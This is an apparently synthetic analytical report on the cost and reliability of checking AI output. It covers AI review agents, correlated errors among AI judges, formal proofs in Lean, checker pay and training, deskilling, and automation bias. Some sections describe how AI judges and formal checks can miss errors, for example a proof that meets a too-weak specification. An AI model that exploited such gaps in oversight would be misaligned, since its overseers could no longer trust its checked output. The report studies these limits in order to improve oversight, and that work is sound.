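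Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 2,456 pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. AI agents had written the code in all of them. Projects merged 68.4 per cent of those that only people had commented on, and 45.2 per cent of those that only AI review agents had commented on. A person normally decides whether to merge, and a pull request that attracts no human comment may be one that nobody wanted, so the difference does not show that AI reviews are worse.

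Chowdhury and Ferdous also examined the comments on 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that projects then closed without merging. They counted a comment as "signal" if it raised a serious matter such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. In 60 per cent of these pull requests, no more than 30 per cent of the comments were signal, and 12 of the 13 review agents averaged below 60 per cent signal. They did not do the same for merged pull requests, so they cannot tell whether poor comments led projects to abandon the changes. An earlier study they cite, which gives more direct evidence of wasted reading, found that developers acted on 60 per cent of human comments but between 1 and 19 per cent of comments from review agents.

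### Why a second AI may add little

One way to deal with an unreliable AI judge is to add another. Suppose each judge misses 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). In general, for two judges with the same miss rate,

joint miss rate = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5 per cent. The second judge then catches fewer than half of the errors that got past the first, instead of nine-tenths.

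Errors by current models are about this strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Each model made only about 30 errors on the 400 questions, so the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68. On a separate set of 300 questions about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

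Choosing models from different companies did not help. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between a leading model and a small open model (0.07), but the small models made far more mistakes. A vote among all six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

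Larger panels have the same problem. A panel of *n* judges provides about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of additional models could bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

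The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreement. Panels can also be useful despite correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 votes, but together they did better than any one of them.

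In the earlier example, 5 per cent of the market reports are wrong and each mistake costs the buyer $400. An AI judge that catches 90 per cent of errors lets through five wrong reports in every 1,000. A second AI judge with the same miss rate, whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, would catch an average of 2.25 of those five. That would save the buyer 90 cents a report, so the second judge is worth using if it costs a few cents a report. A person who misses 20 per cent of errors, but for reasons unrelated to the first judge's, would catch four of the five on average, and would therefore be the better second checker despite missing twice as many errors overall.

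But the person charges $10 a report, and a human check is now worth only $1.60, compared with $16 without an AI judge. The check is worth buying only if a mistake costs at least $2,500, up from $250. A good AI judge therefore substitutes for human checkers on ordinary reports, even if people catch many of the errors it misses. If some errors are hard for both the AI judge and people to see, the human check is worth even less.

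### Mixing human labels with AI judgements

An organisation may only want to know how often its AI is right, without catching every mistake. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare two ways of finding out. In the first, people label a random sample of outputs as right or wrong. The number of labels they need is

*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *e*²

where *a* is the true accuracy and *e* is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically misses. If 90 per cent of outputs are right and the standard error should be one percentage point, people have to label 900 outputs.

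In the second, an AI judge assesses a large number of outputs, and people label a smaller set to measure the judge's own mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts a share *s* of right outputs, a share *f* of wrong ones and a share *q* of all outputs. The true accuracy is then (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*), and the uncertainty in the estimate has two parts:

*e*² = *A* ÷ human labels + *D* ÷ AI judgements

*A* = [*a*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *a*)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]² ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

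*D* = *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

The first part comes from not knowing exactly how often the judge errs, and the second from judging a limited number of outputs. The cheapest mix is

human labels ÷ AI judgements = √[(*A* × price of an AI judgement) ÷ (*D* × price of a human label)]

This favours more human labels when they are cheap, when AI judgements are expensive, or when uncertainty about the judge's mistakes is the larger problem. In the table, a human label costs $10 and an AI judgement costs one cent. Both judges accept 95 per cent of correct outputs.

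| | No AI judge | Judge accepts 10% of wrong outputs | Judge accepts 30% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall accuracy | – | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| Human labels | 900 | 742 | 1,444 |
| AI judgements | – | about 35,400 | about 60,200 |
| Total cost | $9,000 | $7,771 | $15,038 |

The two judges have almost the same overall accuracy, but using the first reduces the number of human labels needed by 18 per cent, while using the second increases it by 60 per cent. Overall accuracy is misleading here because most outputs are right, so a judge that accepts nearly everything will usually be correct. An organisation with the second judge would do better to ignore it and pay people to label a random sample.

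Even if AI judgements were free and unlimited, this method would still need at least *A* ÷ *e*², or 708, human labels for the first judge. As with any random sample, however, that number does not grow with the volume of output as long as the judge and the reports stay similar.

AI judges rarely passed this test when Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a second exam that included images. The largest saving was about 31 per cent, when GPT-5.5 judged a much weaker model. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 per cent of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as using no judge. Real savings would be smaller, because people would also have to find enough wrong answers to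 measure how often the judge accepts them.

Other statistical methods can do better by relying on the judge only as far as it proves useful. But Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof avoids the problem of correlated judgements because a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones, not whether the argument sounds right. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, in which a person or an AI writes the definitions, the statement and the proof. Once Lean accepts a proof, others can rely on it without reading it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this reduces repeated manual checking, since no mathematician can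 personally verify every result.

People must still confirm that the statement proved is the one they wanted. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition, so Lean would correctly accept the proof even though the program is useless. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

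On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, as Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out.

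For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the full proof. OpenAI had not said that it had, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and noted in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. Lean's own checker has also had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through.

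Even so, a formal proof can save a lot of reading. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to check a manuscript and one hour to check a formal statement. Reading all 722 manuscripts would take 14,440 hours. If the 45 per cent with code needed only an hour each, the total would fall to about 8,300 hours. The manuscripts without code would take up 96 per cent of that time. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that, for an earlier OpenAI release in August, a person can check twelve formal statements instead of reading 249 pages.

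Authors can now do some of this work before anyone else sees a paper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. At the start-up Axiom, an AI translates a problem into Lean and proves it, and human mathematicians then write the academic explanation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). If an AI translates the problem, somebody has to check that the translation is correct.

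Mathematicians check more than correctness. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports complaints that OpenAI had not followed the field's academic norms. The company replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The proof checker Lean cannot be used to settle such a dispute or to judge whether a theorem is interesting enough to publish.

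Using proofs about ordinary software also requires people who understand the proofs' limits. For example, a proof might show that inputs up to a certain size cannot cause memory errors in a software library if the program runs only one thread (sequence of instructions) at a time. If a company uses the library with larger inputs or runs several threads at once, someone needs to notice that the proof does not cover its case. The proof also does not show that the program calculates the right answer.

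### Whether cheap evaluation leads to more of it

If machine checks become cheap enough, organisations may buy many more of them. Hill calls this the Jevons hypothesis for machine evaluation and sets three conditions for it. The cost and delay of an evaluation must fall a long way, organisations must have many things they would like to evaluate but do not, and other costs must not make up most of the total. Those costs include gathering evidence, setting criteria, routing the results and handling exceptions, so a model call that costs a hundredth of a cent can still be part of an expensive evaluation. The hypothesis could also fail because the law limits automation or because people do not trust the evaluator.

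A company might check every transaction instead of a sample, assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, or evaluate work at each stage instead of only at the end. It might also have one machine check another's evaluations.

Hill expects human work to fall where criteria are stable and errors are easy to measure, but to rise where more machine checks uncover exceptions that nobody would otherwise have seen. For a firm whose staff used to check a sample and now check only what a machine refers to them, human hours rise if

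share referred × (time per referred case ÷ time per ordinary check) > share previously checked

In the earlier example, a firm's staff checked 1,000 of 10,000 transactions. Suppose 1 per cent of the 10,000 are wrong and a machine now screens them all. It catches 90 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 correct transactions, so staff receive 585 cases. If each takes twice as long as an ordinary check, because the easy cases never reach staff, human hours rise by 17 per cent. Staff also find 90 errors instead of about 10. If the machine wrongly flags only 2 per cent of correct transactions, staff receive 288 cases and their hours fall by 42 per cent.

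Using more criteria increases hours again. If each criterion wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct transactions, and the flags are unrelated, three criteria produce about 290 false alarms and twenty produce about 1,800. Checking 1,800 false alarms would more than triple the staff's original hours. Cheaper machine evaluation can therefore increase human checking even when output does not grow.

The evidence on the hypothesis is indirect. At the software company that doubled its output, automated reviews grew roughly fourteenfold and human review time also rose. But developers were submitting about three times as many changes, so cheaper evaluation was not the only cause. On Community Notes, AI filters reject most AI-written drafts before volunteers see them, which prevents some of the human work that cheap drafting would otherwise create. Organisations can also keep human hours down by ignoring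 much of what the machines flag, as developers apparently do with most comments from review agents.

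## Jobs, pay and training for people who check

Cheap AI output can increase the hours people spend checking without increasing their pay. Translators earn less per word for post-editing machine translations than for translating, although radiologists' pay has risen along with their workload. Pay depends largely on how many people can do the work, who sets the price, and whether buyers can tell a good check from a bad one.

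### Why more work can come with lower pay

For small changes, a standard supply-and-demand calculation gives

percentage change in pay ≈ (growth in demand − growth in supply) ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

Growth in demand is the percentage increase in the checking that clients would buy if pay stayed the same, and growth in supply is the percentage increase in the hours that people would offer at the same pay. The elasticity of supply is the percentage rise in hours offered for each 1 per cent rise in pay. It is low where checkers need years of training and a licence, and high where many people already have the skills. The numbers in the table are invented, and the elasticity of demand is 0.5 in every row.

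| | Growth in demand | Growth in supply | Elasticity of supply | Pay | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people qualify | 20% | 0% | 0.5 | +20% | +10% |
| Many people qualify | 20% | 0% | 4.5 | +4% | +18% |
| Many qualify, and people who have lost other work join them | 20% | 30% | 4.5 | −2% | +21% |

In the last row, checkers work a fifth more hours for slightly lower pay. AI alone can produce this result if it creates checking work and also displaces illustrators or writers who can do that work.

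Clients often set a fixed price for a job before anyone knows how long it will take. Southern describes a client who offered the illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take about 15 minutes, which would have paid more than $130 an hour. If each had taken two hours, as some AI-made tarot cards did for another freelancer, Van Linda would have earned $17 to $19 an hour. He charges $65 an hour and turned the job down.

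Careful checkers also have trouble charging more if clients can't judge how thorough a check is. In the earlier example where 5 per cent of market reports are wrong, a careful check that catches 80 per cent of errors is worth $16, so a quick one that catches 20 per cent is worth $4. Clients would pay $10 for the careful check if they could tell the two apart. Otherwise they will probably choose whichever costs less, and may not discover the difference until a mistake does damage.

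Some evidence suggests that freelancers' qualifications have come to matter less. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with stronger credentials and reputations had a clear advantage in getting hired, according to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of a study by Siddiq and Zhang. That advantage shrank by 6.2 per cent after ChatGPT's release and by 10.3 per cent by early 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, cheaper freelancers won 7.9 per cent more contracts. The study covers freelancers in general, and its data cannot show why clients chose one person over another. Clients may have been right to think that, with AI, a cheaper freelancer would do just as well.

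### Jobs that produce and jobs that judge

If AI were shifting work from producing to judging, employment should grow faster in occupations that consist mostly of judging. Gan tested this with the scores for 19,265 US task statements, averaged by occupation. Insurance underwriters mostly judge, with a score of 30 per cent production, while proofreaders score 48 per cent and mathematicians 73 per cent.

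Across 323 groups of white-collar occupations, those with more production grew more slowly in every period since 2012.

| Period | Slower employment growth for each 10 percentage points more production |
|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0.9% a year |
| 2016–2019 | 1.4% a year |
| 2019–2022 | 1.0% a year |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4% a year |

The gap was as large before the pandemic as after ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have created it. AI could still have widened it moderately without the test detecting the change. Gan estimates that the data could reliably show a break only if the effect had grown by about 0.9 percentage points a year, which would nearly double it.

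Most of the gap is between broad families of occupations. Office support involves a lot of production and has grown slowly, while management and health care involve more judging and have grown quickly. An ageing population that needs more nurses would produce this pattern even without AI. When Gan compared only occupations within the same family, the gap for 2019–2025 shrank by four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant.

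Gan also compared the same occupation across industries. If AI were responsible, production-heavy jobs should have done worse in industries that had adopted AI early. On one measure of early adoption, they did worse by about half a per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. But the estimate for 2016–2019 was just as large, though less certain, and the one for 2019–2025 was close to zero. Industries that use a lot of AI also use a lot of other software, and Gan cannot separate their effects with these data.

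The result most suggestive of an AI effect comes from data on the use of Anthropic's Claude models. Gan divided occupations into four groups by whether they were above or below the median for production and for Claude use. Between 2022 and 2025, average employment fell by 4.6 per cent in the group above the median for both, and grew by between 3.4 and 6.9 per cent in the other three. However, the usage data begin in December 2024, late in the period, and employers in a shrinking occupation may turn to AI because they are short of staff. The fall is also not clearly larger than the separate patterns for production and AI use would predict when added together.

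Average wages grew slightly faster in production-heavy occupations. Lower demand for this work would normally slow wage growth, but the average could still rise faster if the lowest-paid workers left first. For example, if an office has one clerk earning $40,000 and another earning $60,000, the average wage rises from $50,000 to $60,000 without anyone getting a raise when the first clerk leaves.

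### Cleaning up AI output

The most widely quoted sign of new checking work is an 87 per cent rise in Freelancer.com listings for correcting AI output, a figure the site gave to the Guardian. According to Southern, graphic design was the largest category, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. Freelancer.com's chief executive, Matt Barrie, said the clients are often small companies and entrepreneurs who use AI for a first attempt and then run into problems they can't solve.

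The rise started from a small base. If the reported 10,760 listings are the June 2026 level, there were about 5,750 in August 2025. If they are instead the total for the whole period, then at 20 hours each they would have provided about 215,000 hours of work, enough for about 120 full-time jobs worldwide. If that many listings appeared every month, they would provide enough work for about 1,400 full-time jobs.

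Other marketplaces also report growth, but they measure different things. Upwork counted 70 per cent more jobs fixing AI output than a year earlier. Fiverr said searches for "AI cleanup" services had risen more than twentyfold since 2023, though a search may not lead to a job.

Listings also don't show whether a client hired anyone, how long the work took or what it paid. Competition for work is intense. Across all types of work, the average project on Freelancer.com attracted 54 bids in 2025. If a bid takes ten minutes to write, freelancers together spend nine unpaid hours bidding on each project.

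Listings also don't show what the clean-up work replaced. If a client who once paid an illustrator $1,000 for a set of pictures now pays $300 to repair AI-made ones, that creates a new listing even though the client is spending 70 per cent less. Southern cites a study that found postings for the writing and coding jobs most exposed to automation fell 21 per cent relative to less exposed jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

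Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026) reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in the year to early 2026, while average earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent. Total earnings from these contracts therefore rose by about 65 per cent (1.9 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65), but freelancers had to complete more contracts to earn the same. The contracts include making things with AI as well as correcting its output.

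More complex work seems to pay better. Chin and colleagues cite earlier Upwork research that found growing demand for services that include supervising, reviewing and correcting AI output, while simple AI tasks became more common but paid less. In their own data, fixed-price postings related to AI had budgets about 52 per cent higher than other postings in the same category and month. This is consistent with the fall in average earnings, because AI-related jobs can pay more than other jobs while paying less than they used to. However, a posted budget is only what a client offers, and a higher budget may be for a larger project.

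Much of the extra checking falls to people in existing jobs, so it never appears in job listings. The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026) quotes a retail director who had to check AI-generated information against her own research and then meet with other supervisors to deal with the problems.

### Experts who grade AI answers

AI companies pay much more for some kinds of checking. Mercor, a start-up that supplies them with professionals, hires people to judge how well a model performs small tasks such as writing a financial memo or drafting a legal brief. The graders score each answer against a detailed list of criteria. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor claims on its website that its average rate is $86 an hour. Contractors have no set hours, and projects last for weeks or months.

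Advertised rates can be far higher. Recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But rates vary widely between platforms. In December 2026, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents was $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another, according to *The AI Training Rate Card*, an analysis of public listings by the job board AITraining.jobs. The category covers many different jobs, so some of the gap probably reflects harder work. Advertised rates also don't show how much people earn, which depends on how many hours of work they get.

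The typical Mercor contractor seems to earn a part-time income. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor paid 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average. At $86 an hour, that is roughly an hour and a half of work a day, or 11 hours a week. Together, the contractors would do as much work as about 9,400 full-time staff. This is a substantial new source of expert checking, and probably much larger than the clean-up work on Freelancer.com.

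Despite the high rates, contractors have little bargaining power if many people want the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees facing a bad job market. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* reports that some of Mercor's contractors have complained about their treatment.

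The work may also be temporary, because graders' judgements help AI companies train models that need less grading. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". In their model, the knowledge that machines gain from experts each year equals the hours experts spend applying their judgement times the fraction of that judgement that software captures. Experts as a group might do better to withhold their knowledge, but each has a reason to accept the paid work, since someone else with similar experience will do it if they don't.

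Something similar may be happening in content moderation, where people remove violent or illegal posts from social media. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that AI is taking over more of the work and that many of the moderators who helped train it seem likely to lose their jobs. The curse is weaker where the work keeps changing. For example, someone still has to grade a model's answers about a new law, even if the model has learned from last year's legal briefs.

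### Data workers on $15 an hour

Many people who rate AI answers earn a small fraction of what Mercor advertises. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. These workers train, test and rate AI systems, usually for contractors of large technology companies. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

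These workers also spend time waiting at their computers for tasks to appear. Two-thirds waited at least three hours a week and 26 per cent waited more than eight, but only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. A worker with median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns less than $12 per hour at the computer. Only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

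These conditions may make the checking worse as well as unpleasant. More than half of the workers who have to finish each task within an estimated time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all those surveyed, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. A company could therefore buy more checks from these workers without catching many more errors.

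The survey is small, and the organisations behind it campaign for better conditions, so its figures may not represent all American data workers. But the gap between $15 and $86 an hour makes sense if far more people can judge whether a search result is relevant than whether a legal brief is sound.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer checkers later

AI may shrink the supply of qualified checkers if people learn to judge work by first producing it. A junior accountant who prepares hundreds of tax returns learns where mistakes usually occur by making them and having them corrected. If AI prepares the returns, firms may hire fewer juniors, and fewer people will have the experience to check returns ten years later.

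Gan's rule is that the number of senior checkers next year equals the number of this year's seniors who stay plus the number of people who started as juniors some years ago and now qualify.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior checkers, of whom 5 per cent leave each year. It hires 100 juniors a year, and half of them qualify after ten years. The 50 people who qualify each year replace the 50 who leave. If AI leads firms to halve their junior hiring, the number of seniors stays the same for ten years, because the people who qualify in that time have already started.

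| Years since hiring halved | Juniors hired a year | Senior checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 50 | 799 |
| 30 | 50 | 679 |
| Eventually | 50 | 500 |

The same delay slows the recovery. If firms notice a shortage in year 15, when there are 887 seniors, and immediately return to hiring 100 juniors a year, the number of seniors keeps falling for another ten years, to 732.

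The seniors who remain may also be less skilled. In a second equation, Gan assumes that a person's judgement improves with the amount of production work they do and fades over time. If there are 20 per cent fewer seniors and each is 10 per cent worse at checking, total checking capacity falls by 28 per cent. The loss of skill is the more distinctive prediction because it follows only if people learn by producing, whereas hiring fewer juniors would eventually mean fewer seniors under any theory in which juniors become seniors.

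Catalini and colleagues call the problem the "Missing Junior Loop" and include formal education and simulated practice:

growth in expertise = learning rate × education^*γ* × (routine work + fidelity × simulated practice)^(1 − *γ*) − expertise lost over time

The exponent *γ* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the skill comes from theory. Fidelity is how much an hour of simulated practice teaches compared with an hour of real work. Suppose theory and practice matter equally (*γ* = 0.5), and AI cuts a junior's routine work from 1,000 hours a year to 250. The junior then learns half as fast. Adding 750 hours of simulation with a fidelity of 0.4 brings learning back to 74 per cent of its former rate. Restoring the full rate would take either 1,875 hours of simulation (about a full working year) or four times as much education.

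Because the equation multiplies practice by education, it also implies that someone with no practice learns nothing, however much education they get. Catalini and colleagues do not test this. People can learn some kinds of checking mainly from theory. For example, a mathematics student can learn to find a faulty step in a proof without having proved anything important.

AI also shifts more of the cost of training onto firms. If a firm pays a junior $50,000 a year and the junior's drafts are worth $45,000 to it, training costs the firm only $5,000. If AI can produce the same drafts for almost nothing, the firm is paying nearly the full $50,000 for training, and the junior may take the resulting skill to a competitor. Each firm would then prefer to hire seniors trained elsewhere, but the supply would eventually run out if every firm stopped training.

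### What has happened to junior hiring

Some evidence suggests that young workers have already lost opportunities. Gan cites Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's study of payroll records, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers after late 2022. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate work rather than to assist them. In August 2026 the same researchers put the gap at 19 per cent.

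Hosseini and Lichtinger used résumés to study firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their business. Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. The firms hired fewer juniors but did not lay off more of them, and senior employment showed no similar change. This is close to the pattern that would cause the training problem, although firms that advertise such jobs may differ from others in many ways.

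Remote work is a rival explanation. The occupations most exposed to AI are often ones that people can do from home, and firms may be reluctant to hire beginners whom nobody can supervise in person. When Lambert and Schindler included both explanations in the same analysis of hiring, the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Gan found no effect of AI or production work on whether young people in the labour force had a job. The test could detect a change of about 0.8 percentage points, but it would miss the most likely kind of harm. A graduate who can't find an accounting job and becomes a waiter is counted as an employed waiter, and the data don't show that they wanted to work in accounting.

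Freelance marketplaces show a clearer loss of beginners' work. Huxiu reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell from nearly 15 per cent of the total in 2024 to less than 9 per cent in 2025. Their number fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for all projects. Clients asked for expert experience on nearly half of the AI-related projects in IT. They may be doing the simple jobs themselves with AI, and so getting some of the practice that beginners would have had.

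### Skills people lose and other ways to learn

Experienced people can lose skills too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

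One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to draw their attention to suspicious spots. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. The doctors had also already learned the skill, so the study provides little evidence on whether beginners who always work with AI would acquire it. The loss of skill may do little harm to patients if AI is always available and reliable, but it matters more if the doctor's job is to notice what the AI has missed.

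Catalini and colleagues answer their own warning by arguing that AI can provide better practice than routine work did. A firm could keep old reports with known errors and ask trainees to find the mistakes. If 5 per cent of real reports are wrong, a trainee who checks 20 will come across one wrong report on average. If half the reports in a training set are wrong, the average rises to ten, and the trainee can learn immediately which ones they missed. Trainees could likewise assess ten-year-old business plans and find out within minutes how each one turned out.

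Such training works only for errors that somebody has already found, and a new model may make different ones. Trainees who know that half the reports are wrong may read more suspiciously than they would at work. Someone also has to pay for the trainees' time, because the practice produces nothing a client would buy.

Evidence from schools suggests that how students use AI during practice affects how much they learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students AI help while they practised mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, but its users did no better than the students who had practised without AI. School mathematics has clear right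 answers, so the results may not carry over to judging a contract or an X-ray.

The prediction of a delayed shortage of checkers remains untested. Gan's illustrative scenario uses delays of 6, 10 and 15 years from 2022, so the shortage could begin between 2028 and 2037. It would do little harm if better AI had reduced the need for human checkers by then, or if people could move into checking from other careers. To find out whether production work teaches judgement, researchers would have to follow juniors who did different amounts of it and later compare how many errors they catch.

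## Whether human oversight can keep pace with volume

Training new checkers takes years, so in the short run roughly the same number of people must handle however much AI produces. Gan describes the result with a formula:

checked share = machine share + (1 − machine share) × (human capacity ÷ human workload)

The machine share is the fraction of outputs that machines can check, whatever the volume. The human workload is the time people would need to check the rest. In Gan's example, machines can check a fifth of the outputs and staff have time for half of the rest, so 60 per cent are checked (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If volume doubles, the same staff have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). Checking everything would then take four times as many staff.

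If volume keeps growing, the share of AI work that gets checked approaches the 20 per cent that machines can handle. Catalini and colleagues compare the growth of AI work with human oversight alone, so they find that the share people can verify eventually falls towards zero.

### How delays build up

Checking slows down well before staff run out of hours, because outputs arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, one checker handles outputs one at a time, and both the arrivals and the length of each check vary at random. The average time from an output's arrival to the end of its check is

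time per check ÷ (1 − utilisation)

When a checker spends 80 per cent of working time checking, waiting and checking together take five times as long as the check alone. At 95 per cent, they take 20 times as long. A 19 per cent rise in volume, from the first level to the second, therefore lengthens the turnaround for a half-hour check from two and a half working hours to ten. At 100 per cent, the queue grows without limit. Delays are shorter if several checkers share a queue, but they still rise steeply near full capacity.

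Skimming removes most of the delay. If the checker at 95 per cent utilisation spends 27 minutes on each output instead of 30, utilisation falls to 85.5 per cent and average turnaround drops from ten hours to about three. An overloaded team therefore has a strong reason to check less carefully, since people will notice getting results seven hours sooner and hardly anyone will notice that each check was three minutes shorter.

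### Why hours overstate capacity

People can also miss errors because they trust the machine, even when they take the full time for a check. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on this tendency, known as automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

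| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, not just from wrong ones misleading them. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

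Catching fewer of the errors in checked outputs can matter as much as checking a smaller share of outputs. If reviewers check 60 per cent of outputs and catch 80 per cent of the errors in them, they catch 48 per cent of all errors. If volume doubles, so that they check only 40 per cent of outputs, and their catch rate falls to 45 per cent, they catch 18 per cent of all errors.

Experts doing their usual work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks like their real ones, while five of the other nine recruited online crowdworkers who had no stake in the result. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases in a pathology experiment. Time pressure did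 not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance made pathologists more accurate overall, and they adopted a harmful AI error in only 0.2 per cent of observations. That figure could be low because pathologists resist wrong advice or because the AI rarely gives it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI. The two results are compatible because the first is a share of all observations and the second is a share of errors.

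Checkers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed only 12 per cent. The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference, but people may look harder when they know they are in a study.

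Better AI makes errors rarer, so each human check may find fewer of them. Suppose a new model cuts the share of wrong market reports from 5 to 1 per cent, and checkers miss 40 per cent of the errors instead of 20. Of every 1,000 reports, four reach customers with an undetected error, down from ten. But checkers now find six errors instead of 40 in the same number of hours.

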